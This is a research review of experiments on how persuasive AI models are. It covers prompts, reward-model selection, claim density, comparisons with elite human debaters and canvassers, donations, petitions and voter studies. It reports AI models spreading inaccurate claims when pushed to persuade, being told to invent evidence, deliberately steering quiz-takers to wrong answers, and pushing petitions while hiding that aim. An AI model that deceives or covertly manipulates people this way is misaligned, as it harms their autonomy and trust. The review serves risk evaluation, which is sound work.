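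Commercial models gained much less from selection. In the second study, it had no detectable effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 combined (−0.08 points). In the third, it added 0.80 points on average, with GPT-4.5 rising from 10.5 to 11.8 and the newer GPT-4o from 11.8 to 12.7. The researchers suspect that heavily post-trained models write similar candidates, which would leave the predictor little to choose between.

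The other training method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate examples. The researchers selected the quarter of conversations in which attitudes had moved furthest beyond what the persuadee's background and starting attitude predicted, then trained the open models on about 9,000 of them. The gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Noise may explain the small gain. How far one person moves in one conversation depends on much besides what was said, so the top quarter must have included many mediocre arguments made to receptive people. A model that imitates those conversations copies the mediocre arguments too, whereas a predictor trained on all the data can average out some of the noise.

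Hackenburg and colleagues call their result for reward-model selection a likely lower bound, because the predictor chose only among replies written under the same instructions. If the software had assigned a persuadee to the storytelling style, for example, all 12 candidates followed that style, so the predictor could not switch to a statistic when one would have worked better. This restriction reduced the variety among the candidates, but it let the researchers separate the effect of selection from the effect of the instructions. The predictor was also trained only on the first study's conversations and was not retrained on those in which it had selected the replies.

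### Eight ways to tell a model to persuade

The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each prescribed a style:

- Under the information prompt, the model was to lead with new evidence, cite studies and build a logical case.
- The debate prompt called for a barrage of different arguments, as from a professional advocate.
- The norms prompt emphasized what other people think.
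- Storytelling relied on personal narratives.
- Moral reframing tied the policy to the persuadee's own values.
- Deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, began with questions and attentive listening before any argument.

An eighth prompt described all six styles and left the model free to mix them.

| Prompt | Gain over basic prompt, all studies (pp) | Gain over basic prompt, third study (pp) | Claims per conversation, third study |
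|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free mixture | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt, with an average effect of 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp. In the first set of conversations, however, which covered only ten issues, the debate prompt was more persuasive than the information prompt.

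The free mixture included the full description of the information style, so a model able to identify the most persuasive style could have used that one alone. The models were less persuasive when given this choice than when told to use the information style, so testing which instructions work is evidently better than asking a model to use whatever works best.

The low scores for deep canvassing and moral reframing are weak evidence of how well these techniques work when humans use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may see an AI as less empathetic, which would weaken any approach that depends on people feeling heard. The conversations were also short, averaging seven turns, and a model that spends the first few listening has less time to argue.

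### Personal details, and conversation itself

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion comes from political microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individual voters. The researchers tried three versions. In the first study, they added the participant's starting attitude and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that included these details and the participant's age, gender, education, party and other traits. In the second and third studies, they gave the same information to the reward model. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no version increased it by more than one point.

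Responding to the individual may still make a model more persuasive. Even without a personal profile, a model read every message the participant wrote and could answer the objections in it. The comparison measured only the added effect of giving the model more information about the person in advance, which was small.

Replacing a single 200-word message with a conversation made a considerably larger difference. It raised the persuasive effect by 2.94 pp for GPT-4o, from 6.1 pp, and by 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5, from 6.9 pp. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

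Conversation's advantage over reading a message may not last. When the researchers contacted people from the first study again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained, which they rightly describe as durable change. Their supplementary tables also report results for people who had only read the message. In the experiment that included both groups, the effect of the conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the effect of the message fell from 6.1 to 3.0, which left the two practically equal. The interval for the message is wide, from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation may still have a modest lasting advantage.

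### Does the number of claims explain the differences?

Hackenburg and colleagues think most of the successful changes work by getting the model to make more factual claims. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. To check the method, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

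Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the randomized conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that claim density also predicted which human persuaders did better.

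Participants' own explanations fit this account. In *Just the Facts*, many people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had not fallen complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, so the AI failed to persuade them partly because it gave them too little information.

The number of claims also seems to be an incomplete explanation of persuasiveness. In the third study, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people less. Presumably, claims about how many neighbours support a policy are less persuasive than claims about what the policy would achieve. Reward-model selection added 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would raise persuasion by about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp, so the reward model must have been choosing replies that were more persuasive for some other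 reason.

Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. In the third study, the information prompt added 17.5 claims over the basic prompt. At 0.30 pp per claim, the expected gain was about five points, but the actual gain was 2.8. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so these figures include the effects of anything else the prompts changed. Claim density probably contributes to persuasion and is certainly a useful warning sign, but it would be a mistake to score a model's persuasiveness by counting its claims.

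That warning sign has been getting stronger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer chatbot the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same policy statements. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison is loose because the 0.70 figure averages over many models and prompts, including some very small models. More claims also don't necessarily mean more influence on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the information prompt was the most effective prompt for changing attitudes but not for changing behaviour.

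### Do false claims do the persuading?

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in the second study, and 72% and 82% in the third. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one, and reward-model selection lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

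The abstract calls this decline systematic, which is slightly too strong. Selection made the commercial models in the third study 0.80 points more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. Among the identically trained open models, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy appears mainly when someone pushes a given model to produce more claims.

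False claims might persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Or they might be a by-product of making so many claims, without themselves adding to persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests the second could happen because a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

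To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever doing so would be more persuasive than telling the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, though the difference in persuasion could easily be due to chance. The researchers count this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product.

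The experiment is weak evidence because the instruction barely changed the model's behaviour. Conversations under the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that study, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of false claims amounts to roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if each false claim were several times as persuasive as a true one, the experiment would probably not have detected the effect.

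In a second analysis, which covers much more data, the researchers related the average attitude change in each randomized condition to both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. Once they accounted for the total, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the studies. False claims seem to have been about as persuasive as true ones.

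In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, however, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds. The two results are compatible if the importance of falsehood depends on the position being argued. A model can cite real studies for or against more social housing without inventing any, but a model arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs short of true statements that help. A truthfulness requirement may therefore do little to limit a model's persuasiveness on contested policies, while it removes much of the material a model could use to promote false factual beliefs.

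### Combining the changes

A campaign that wanted to persuade people would use every method at once. The researchers ran no dedicated experiment on this, but some of their hundreds of combinations of model, training, prompt and personalization came close.

The researchers used cross-fitting to keep lucky results from inflating the estimate. They divided the data into parts and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on some of the parts to identify which combinations persuade best. They then used it to predict the results in a part left out of the training. After repeating this for every part, they calculated the actual average effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

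The 500 conversations had an effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy statement, the effect was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp for the average conversation. Opponents' scores can rise further because they start lower on the 100-point scale.

The versions of the paper differ noticeably only in this estimate. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 26.5 pp for initial opponents, with 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The accepted version reports 26.1 pp, 22.5 claims and 30.0%. It also keeps the preprint's statement that the effect among opponents is 74.3% above average, which matches 26.5 pp; 26.1 pp would be about 72% above average. These differences don't change the conclusion, but anyone quoting the figure should use 26.1 pp.

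Sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of version. Judging by groups of similar size in the second study, an estimate from 500 conversations could be off by about ±1.5 pp, and the estimate for opponents is based on even fewer people. The 15.9 pp figure describes the best combinations the researchers tested, using models available in spring 2025 and a selection method they expect could be improved, so it is not a strict maximum.

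### Do the same instructions work on newer models?

In 2026, a separate team published two survey experiments with 19,145 people on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the second experiment, Americans discussed immigration or the minimum wage with one of four models that were new at the time. The model argued against each person's position on the policy. It received either a plain instruction to persuade or one that emphasized information. In only one conversation did a model refuse, when Claude declined to argue one side and discussed both.

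The outcome was binary, so the figures below are differences from a placebo group in the percentage of people who took the model's side. They cannot be compared with points on the 0–100 attitude scale.

| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

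Averaged over both prompts, Claude ranked first, GPT and Gemini came in the middle and Grok ranked last. The first experiment produced a similar order, and the researchers describe the ranking as stable. But GPT-5 fell from first place with the other prompt to last with the information prompt. The standard errors are between two and five and a half percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. GPT-5's drop is harder to attribute to chance, because GPT also did much worse with the information prompt in the first experiment.

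Overall, the information prompt had no advantage over the plain prompt. Its effect was 14.0 percentage points against 13.7 for the minimum wage, and 15.8 against 18.4 for immigration. This conflicts with the 2025 finding, possibly because the models were different. Newer models may supply plenty of facts without being asked, in which case the instruction would add little and might displace something more useful. Another possible reason is that the new experiment covered only two issues, both familiar to American voters, while the earlier studies covered hundreds.

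To look for that factor, the team had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. However, the team did not randomize the strategies, and the attitude change could easily have caused the suggestions, since a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree.

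The best instruction for one model can be a bad one for another. GPT-5 had an effect of 11.0 percentage points with the information prompt, which had worked best in 2025, and 20.4 with a plainer request. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 result and tested only the information prompt would have underestimated how persuasive GPT-5 could be.

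## Is AI more persuasive than skilled human persuaders?

Most of the results so far compare AI with a control group, or one version of an AI with another, so they don't show whether a person making the same case would have done as well. This matters in practice because evaluators may be tempted to stop measuring once a model argues as well as a person, assuming there is little left to find.

### Why the early comparisons came out even

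*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in AI's favor, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size, so on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, AI's lead would be less than half a point.

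The estimates varied a lot, however, and about 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The average could therefore be near zero even if AI did clearly better in some studies and worse in others. Five of the 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025. Seven came from studies in which people read a single text. Two measured how effective people thought a message was rather than whether it changed their minds.

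Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together to try to separate their effects. Relative to humans, AI did about half a standard deviation worse in single messages than in conversations. The direction is plausible, given how much conversation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the 2025 political experiments. The size is much less certain, because the analysis estimated six coefficients from 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn of overfitting. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, thinks that model, format and topic explain why newer studies find AI ahead. That is probably right, but the evidence for it comes from the newer studies, as the meta-analysis has too few data points to settle it.

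Two of the seven studies show how much the results depend on the experiment's design. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents received the person's age, gender, education, politics and other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people where neither had such details. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher, with a confidence interval from −16% to 77%.

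The original article concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details. The corrected difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), and they withdrew the conclusion. The design also held GPT-4 back by limiting it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while its human opponents wrote more.

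In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a crowd worker, that tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. To motivate the crowd workers, the researchers paid them more when they succeeded.

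Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Some would have chosen that answer anyway, so comparing their accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone is more informative. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more or less persuasive overall than the first experiment's human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people.

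Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz, mostly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz-takers who had confidently kept a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were much less likely to follow Claude afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Experiments with a single conversation may therefore overstate the advantage of an AI that deceives the same person repeatedly.

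The human persuaders in both studies were ordinary participants. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's written messages were at least as persuasive as those of professional political consultants. Until 2026, however, there was little evidence on how AI compares with experts in live conversation.

### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in four studies between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three measured attitudes to ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The researchers recruited five groups of human persuaders and gave most of them generous pay and time to prepare.

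The random laypeople were a representative sample of British Prolific workers. The selected laypeople came from a tournament in which 1,154 workers competed in four rounds over three weeks. The researchers ranked the workers by how much they persuaded a separate pool of people and invited roughly the top tenth.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They voted to argue the policy positions on which they expected to be most persuasive, and the other groups argued the same positions. For the second study, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

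The four best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, and this bonus grew with their effectiveness relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
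| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of live practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of live practice, coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

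The AI's effect was about 13 or 14 percentage points, depending on which studies are pooled. This is an average over six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all using the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

Selecting laypeople by their results in this task seems to have worked about as well as hiring professionals. The selected laypeople came within about a point of the elite debaters, and the intervals overlap widely. The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, despite their experience and much higher pay.

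AI's lead was statistically significant on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among persuadees who started out less favourable to the policy. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting attitude and 3.7 points at the 75th.

Group averages could still hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two studies. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each elite debater held only about 18 conversations and the statistical model pulls noisy individual results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if all the humans had been as persuasive as the AI. Exceptional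 individuals may exist, but these studies found no evidence of them.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second study tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. The returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee. The tool could also show what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

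The debaters then wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

Slowing the AI had a much clearer effect. In the first study, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore added a constrained AI with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

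The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not reliably keep to the requested length. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length every day. If *Ē* is the debaters' average, *M̄* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the sample already collected, the next day's target is

*ℓ* = (*Ē* − *pM̄*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it averages that over the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51.

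The constrained AI and the coached debaters were tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one. Since assignment was random, the limits on length and speed must have caused that difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to claim density. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Persuadees' ratings are consistent with this explanation. When the AI was constrained, their ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

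The debaters' figures complicate this explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation. If that was a 54% increase, the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. They still tied with the constrained AI, which made more than twice as many. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with 4.2 extra points. If persuasion rises at that rate with the logarithm of the number of claims, the constrained AI should have led the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, but the interval around the tie excludes a lead that large.

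Each claim the debaters made was evidently more persuasive. The researchers' regression across all groups likewise puts humans 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims, though the interval runs from −0.1 to 3.0. The delays may also have made the constrained AI less persuasive, since people waited a minute and a half for each short reply. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that keeps length and speed fixed and varies only the number of claims.

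Accuracy varied widely between the models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less so.

### Real money

People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth study measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, or had a neutral chat, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in earlier research on behaviour.

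In the results published in June 2026, the AI raised donations by 17.2 percentage points of the bonus relative to the control group, or about 17p per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.4 points. The interval for the AI's 10.8-point lead runs from 6.4 to 15.1, so there is little doubt that it did better. The abstract's claim that it was "nearly 3x more effective" is much less certain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 points. The true ratio could be well below three or many times higher.

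The people being persuaded rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions didn't mention. The AI may have used all seven better, but people who liked the conversation may also have given high ratings for every technique.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The people being persuaded were also giving away money they had received minutes earlier. The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond opinion scales, but not whether AI would beat a canvasser at getting someone to sign up for £10 a month.

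### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all persuadees to a follow-up survey. The median delay was ten months for the first two attitude studies and five months for the third. By then, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation study, persuadees received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

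The follow-up was not preregistered, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't. But the decline is so large that the choice of which figure to use as *H* matters more than most details of the design. An evaluator worried about on-the-spot decisions, such as sending money to a fraudster, needs the effect measured right after the conversation. For a lasting change in political opinion after a single conversation, 1.9 points is the more relevant number.

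### Did the format favour the AI?

Human persuaders worked under restrictions that hardly affected a machine. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-generated text, and humans couldn't type while waiting for the persuadee's reply. Both rules make the comparison cleaner, but they also slowed people down, and most of AI's lead seems to come from speed. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might have closed part of the gap. We can't tell from the experiments how much, since a prepared answer doesn't always fit the objection.

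Typing puts human persuaders at a disadvantage. The debaters typed 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, whereas people talk at roughly 150. An AI speaking aloud also could not deliver 300 words instantly. AI and the best humans tied when they wrote at the same rate, so much of AI's lead might disappear in spoken conversation.

Face-to-face persuaders might also benefit from rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that give less reason to expect this. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and the other found no gain from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. Neither study compared humans with AI.

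All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked with. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the persuadee already knows and trusts. This is a serious limit, because a friend or a family doctor starts with credibility that a canvasser lacks. The use of paid volunteers as persuadees matters less here, because it probably raised the effects of AI and humans alike. It is therefore more a reason to doubt the size of both effects than the difference between them.

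Linch also distinguishes the typical professional from the best humans alive, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, and puts current AI between the median person and the median professional. This estimate is compatible with AI beating champions in a 14-minute text chat, because it covers a much wider range of abilities, including building relationships and persuading a mass audience, and rests mainly on how little influence AI seems to have outside experiments. The champion debaters in the experiments also may not be the best humans at changing a stranger's mind, because they normally argue to win over judges, which is a different skill.

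### "Human level" as a stopping point

Suppose an internal evaluation has no category above "as persuasive as a human". Let *B* be the effect of the humans who serve as its benchmark. The effect *I* that the evaluation implies can't exceed *B*, so the elicitation shortfall is

*C* − *I* ≥ *H* − *I* ≥ *H* − *B*.

*H* − *B* is 4.1 points with the coached debaters as the benchmark, or 2.5 at the lower end of the interval. Random crowd workers are the cheapest benchmark to recruit, but they give the largest gap, 8.2 points, or 6.7 at the lower end. Two evaluators could therefore both report "human level" for the same model, yet the amount they had certainly missed could differ by several points.

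The restrictions on human persuaders weaken this argument less than they weaken claims about who would win outside an experiment. *H* compares AI with a control group, so letting the debaters paste in prepared text would not have changed it. *B* might have been higher, and if it had reached 14 points, an evaluation that stopped at human level would no longer have a demonstrable shortfall.

*This House Debates AI* compared a model with humans on the quality of their debating, not on attitude change. Twenty experienced debaters faced Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates, and independent raters judged who won. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 on average score, and the study describes it as competitive with humans. But a win rate near 50% doesn't show how far either side would have moved a persuadee's attitude, so a developer who took this result to mean that the model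 was no more persuasive than a good debater would be relying on an untested assumption.

Neither the AI's 13 or 14 points nor the debaters' 9.7 is an upper limit, and Linch suspects that experiments like these don't bring out all of a model's ability. Sending even more text may help less, however. At 294 words per reply over six turns, a persuadee already had more than 1,700 words to read, which takes an average adult about seven of the conversation's 14 minutes. People have little time left to read more claims, so a more persuasive AI would probably have to choose better ones.

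## Do these effects carry over to behaviour and everyday use?

In the experiments so far, people agreed in advance to talk with a persuader, and most of them only had to report an opinion afterwards. A real campaign or fraudster usually wants people to do something, such as sign, donate or vote, and has to get their attention first. An AI that moves opinions by 13 points in an experiment could fail to get people's attention or to get them to act.

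Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply an older idea from political science, that a voter has to receive a message before they can accept it. If *a* is the share of a target population that has a conversation, and *E* is the average effect of the conversation on those people, then the average effect on the whole population is *a* × *E*. Experiments with recruited participants estimate *E*, because nearly everyone in the treatment group has the conversation.

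### Getting people to sign a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants in the persuasion group talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. The control group chatted with an AI about recycling, antibiotics or another neutral topic. Participants counted as signers only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign and submitted the form.

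The conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The first experiment also measured how much money and effort people gave. Persuadees gave the petition's sponsor 8p more of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the sponsor when they could switch it to another charity. They made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised 3p per click, although the effect on clicks was no longer significant when a petition on child poverty was excluded.

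Some people may have signed to please the researchers, but people don't usually give a campaign their real name and email address just to be polite. The signatures and the AI's success at raising small donations for Save the Children are good evidence that these conversations change more than people's ratings on a scale. However, these actions all took little effort or money, and nobody knows whether a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot would get someone to go to a vaccination clinic or a polling station.

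### Why changes of opinion did not predict signatures

The versions of the AI that most increased support for the petition were not consistently the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of instructions) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. We would expect a stronger correlation if people signed because the AI had changed their minds.

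Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but they are based on only 15 and eight data points. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to predict.

The information prompt provides better evidence that effects on opinion and action can differ. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by about as much as they did. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and where they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through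 increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them did best, at 23.7.

The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion, which wins over people who disagree, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. In their data, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and signing increased mostly among those who had. Someone who already worries about mother pigs doesn't need more facts but may need a push to sign.

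An upper reference based on opinions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can get people to act.

### Voters and telephone calls

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate to voters during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish election campaigns. The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people two months before the vote, according to AIhub, and measured their opinions of the candidates and their voting intentions.

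Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him. These shifts are large for a presidential race, and AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the larger one at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement.

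The effects were about 10 points in Canada (roughly 1,500 participants) and Poland (roughly 2,100). The largest effect came from an experiment with 500 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later, Scientific American reports. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts cut their effect by more than half.

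The differences between the contests are probably more informative than any single number. Americans had spent years forming opinions of Donald Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelics. An *E* measured on unfamiliar policies will therefore overstate how much the same model could shift votes in a presidential election.

Campaigns also telephone people. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment published in *PNAS* and led by Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University. An AI held live phone conversations with about 4,300 American adults about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. Whether the AI sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference.

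The experiment extends the evidence on AI persuasion to speech, but all the callers were AI, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better by phone. A survey company had also recruited everyone who took the calls, whereas a campaign dialling strangers has to get them to pick up and stay on the line.

### How many people will talk politics with a chatbot?

To estimate *a*, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to discuss politics with an AI. Advertisements that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks and 55 conversations, or one conversation for every 264 accounts. When the researchers offered $1, 248 people took the survey and 73 conversations included at least two messages from the user. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a summary of a *Science* feature on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, puts the audience for the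 paid offer at 8,000. If that is right, fewer than 1% of that audience sent the AI at least two messages, even when offered payment.

In a survey experiment by the same team, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. If the people who answered the unpaid advertisement were equally persuadable, the average effect across all the accounts reached would be 0.05 points, or about one changed mind for every 2,000 accounts.

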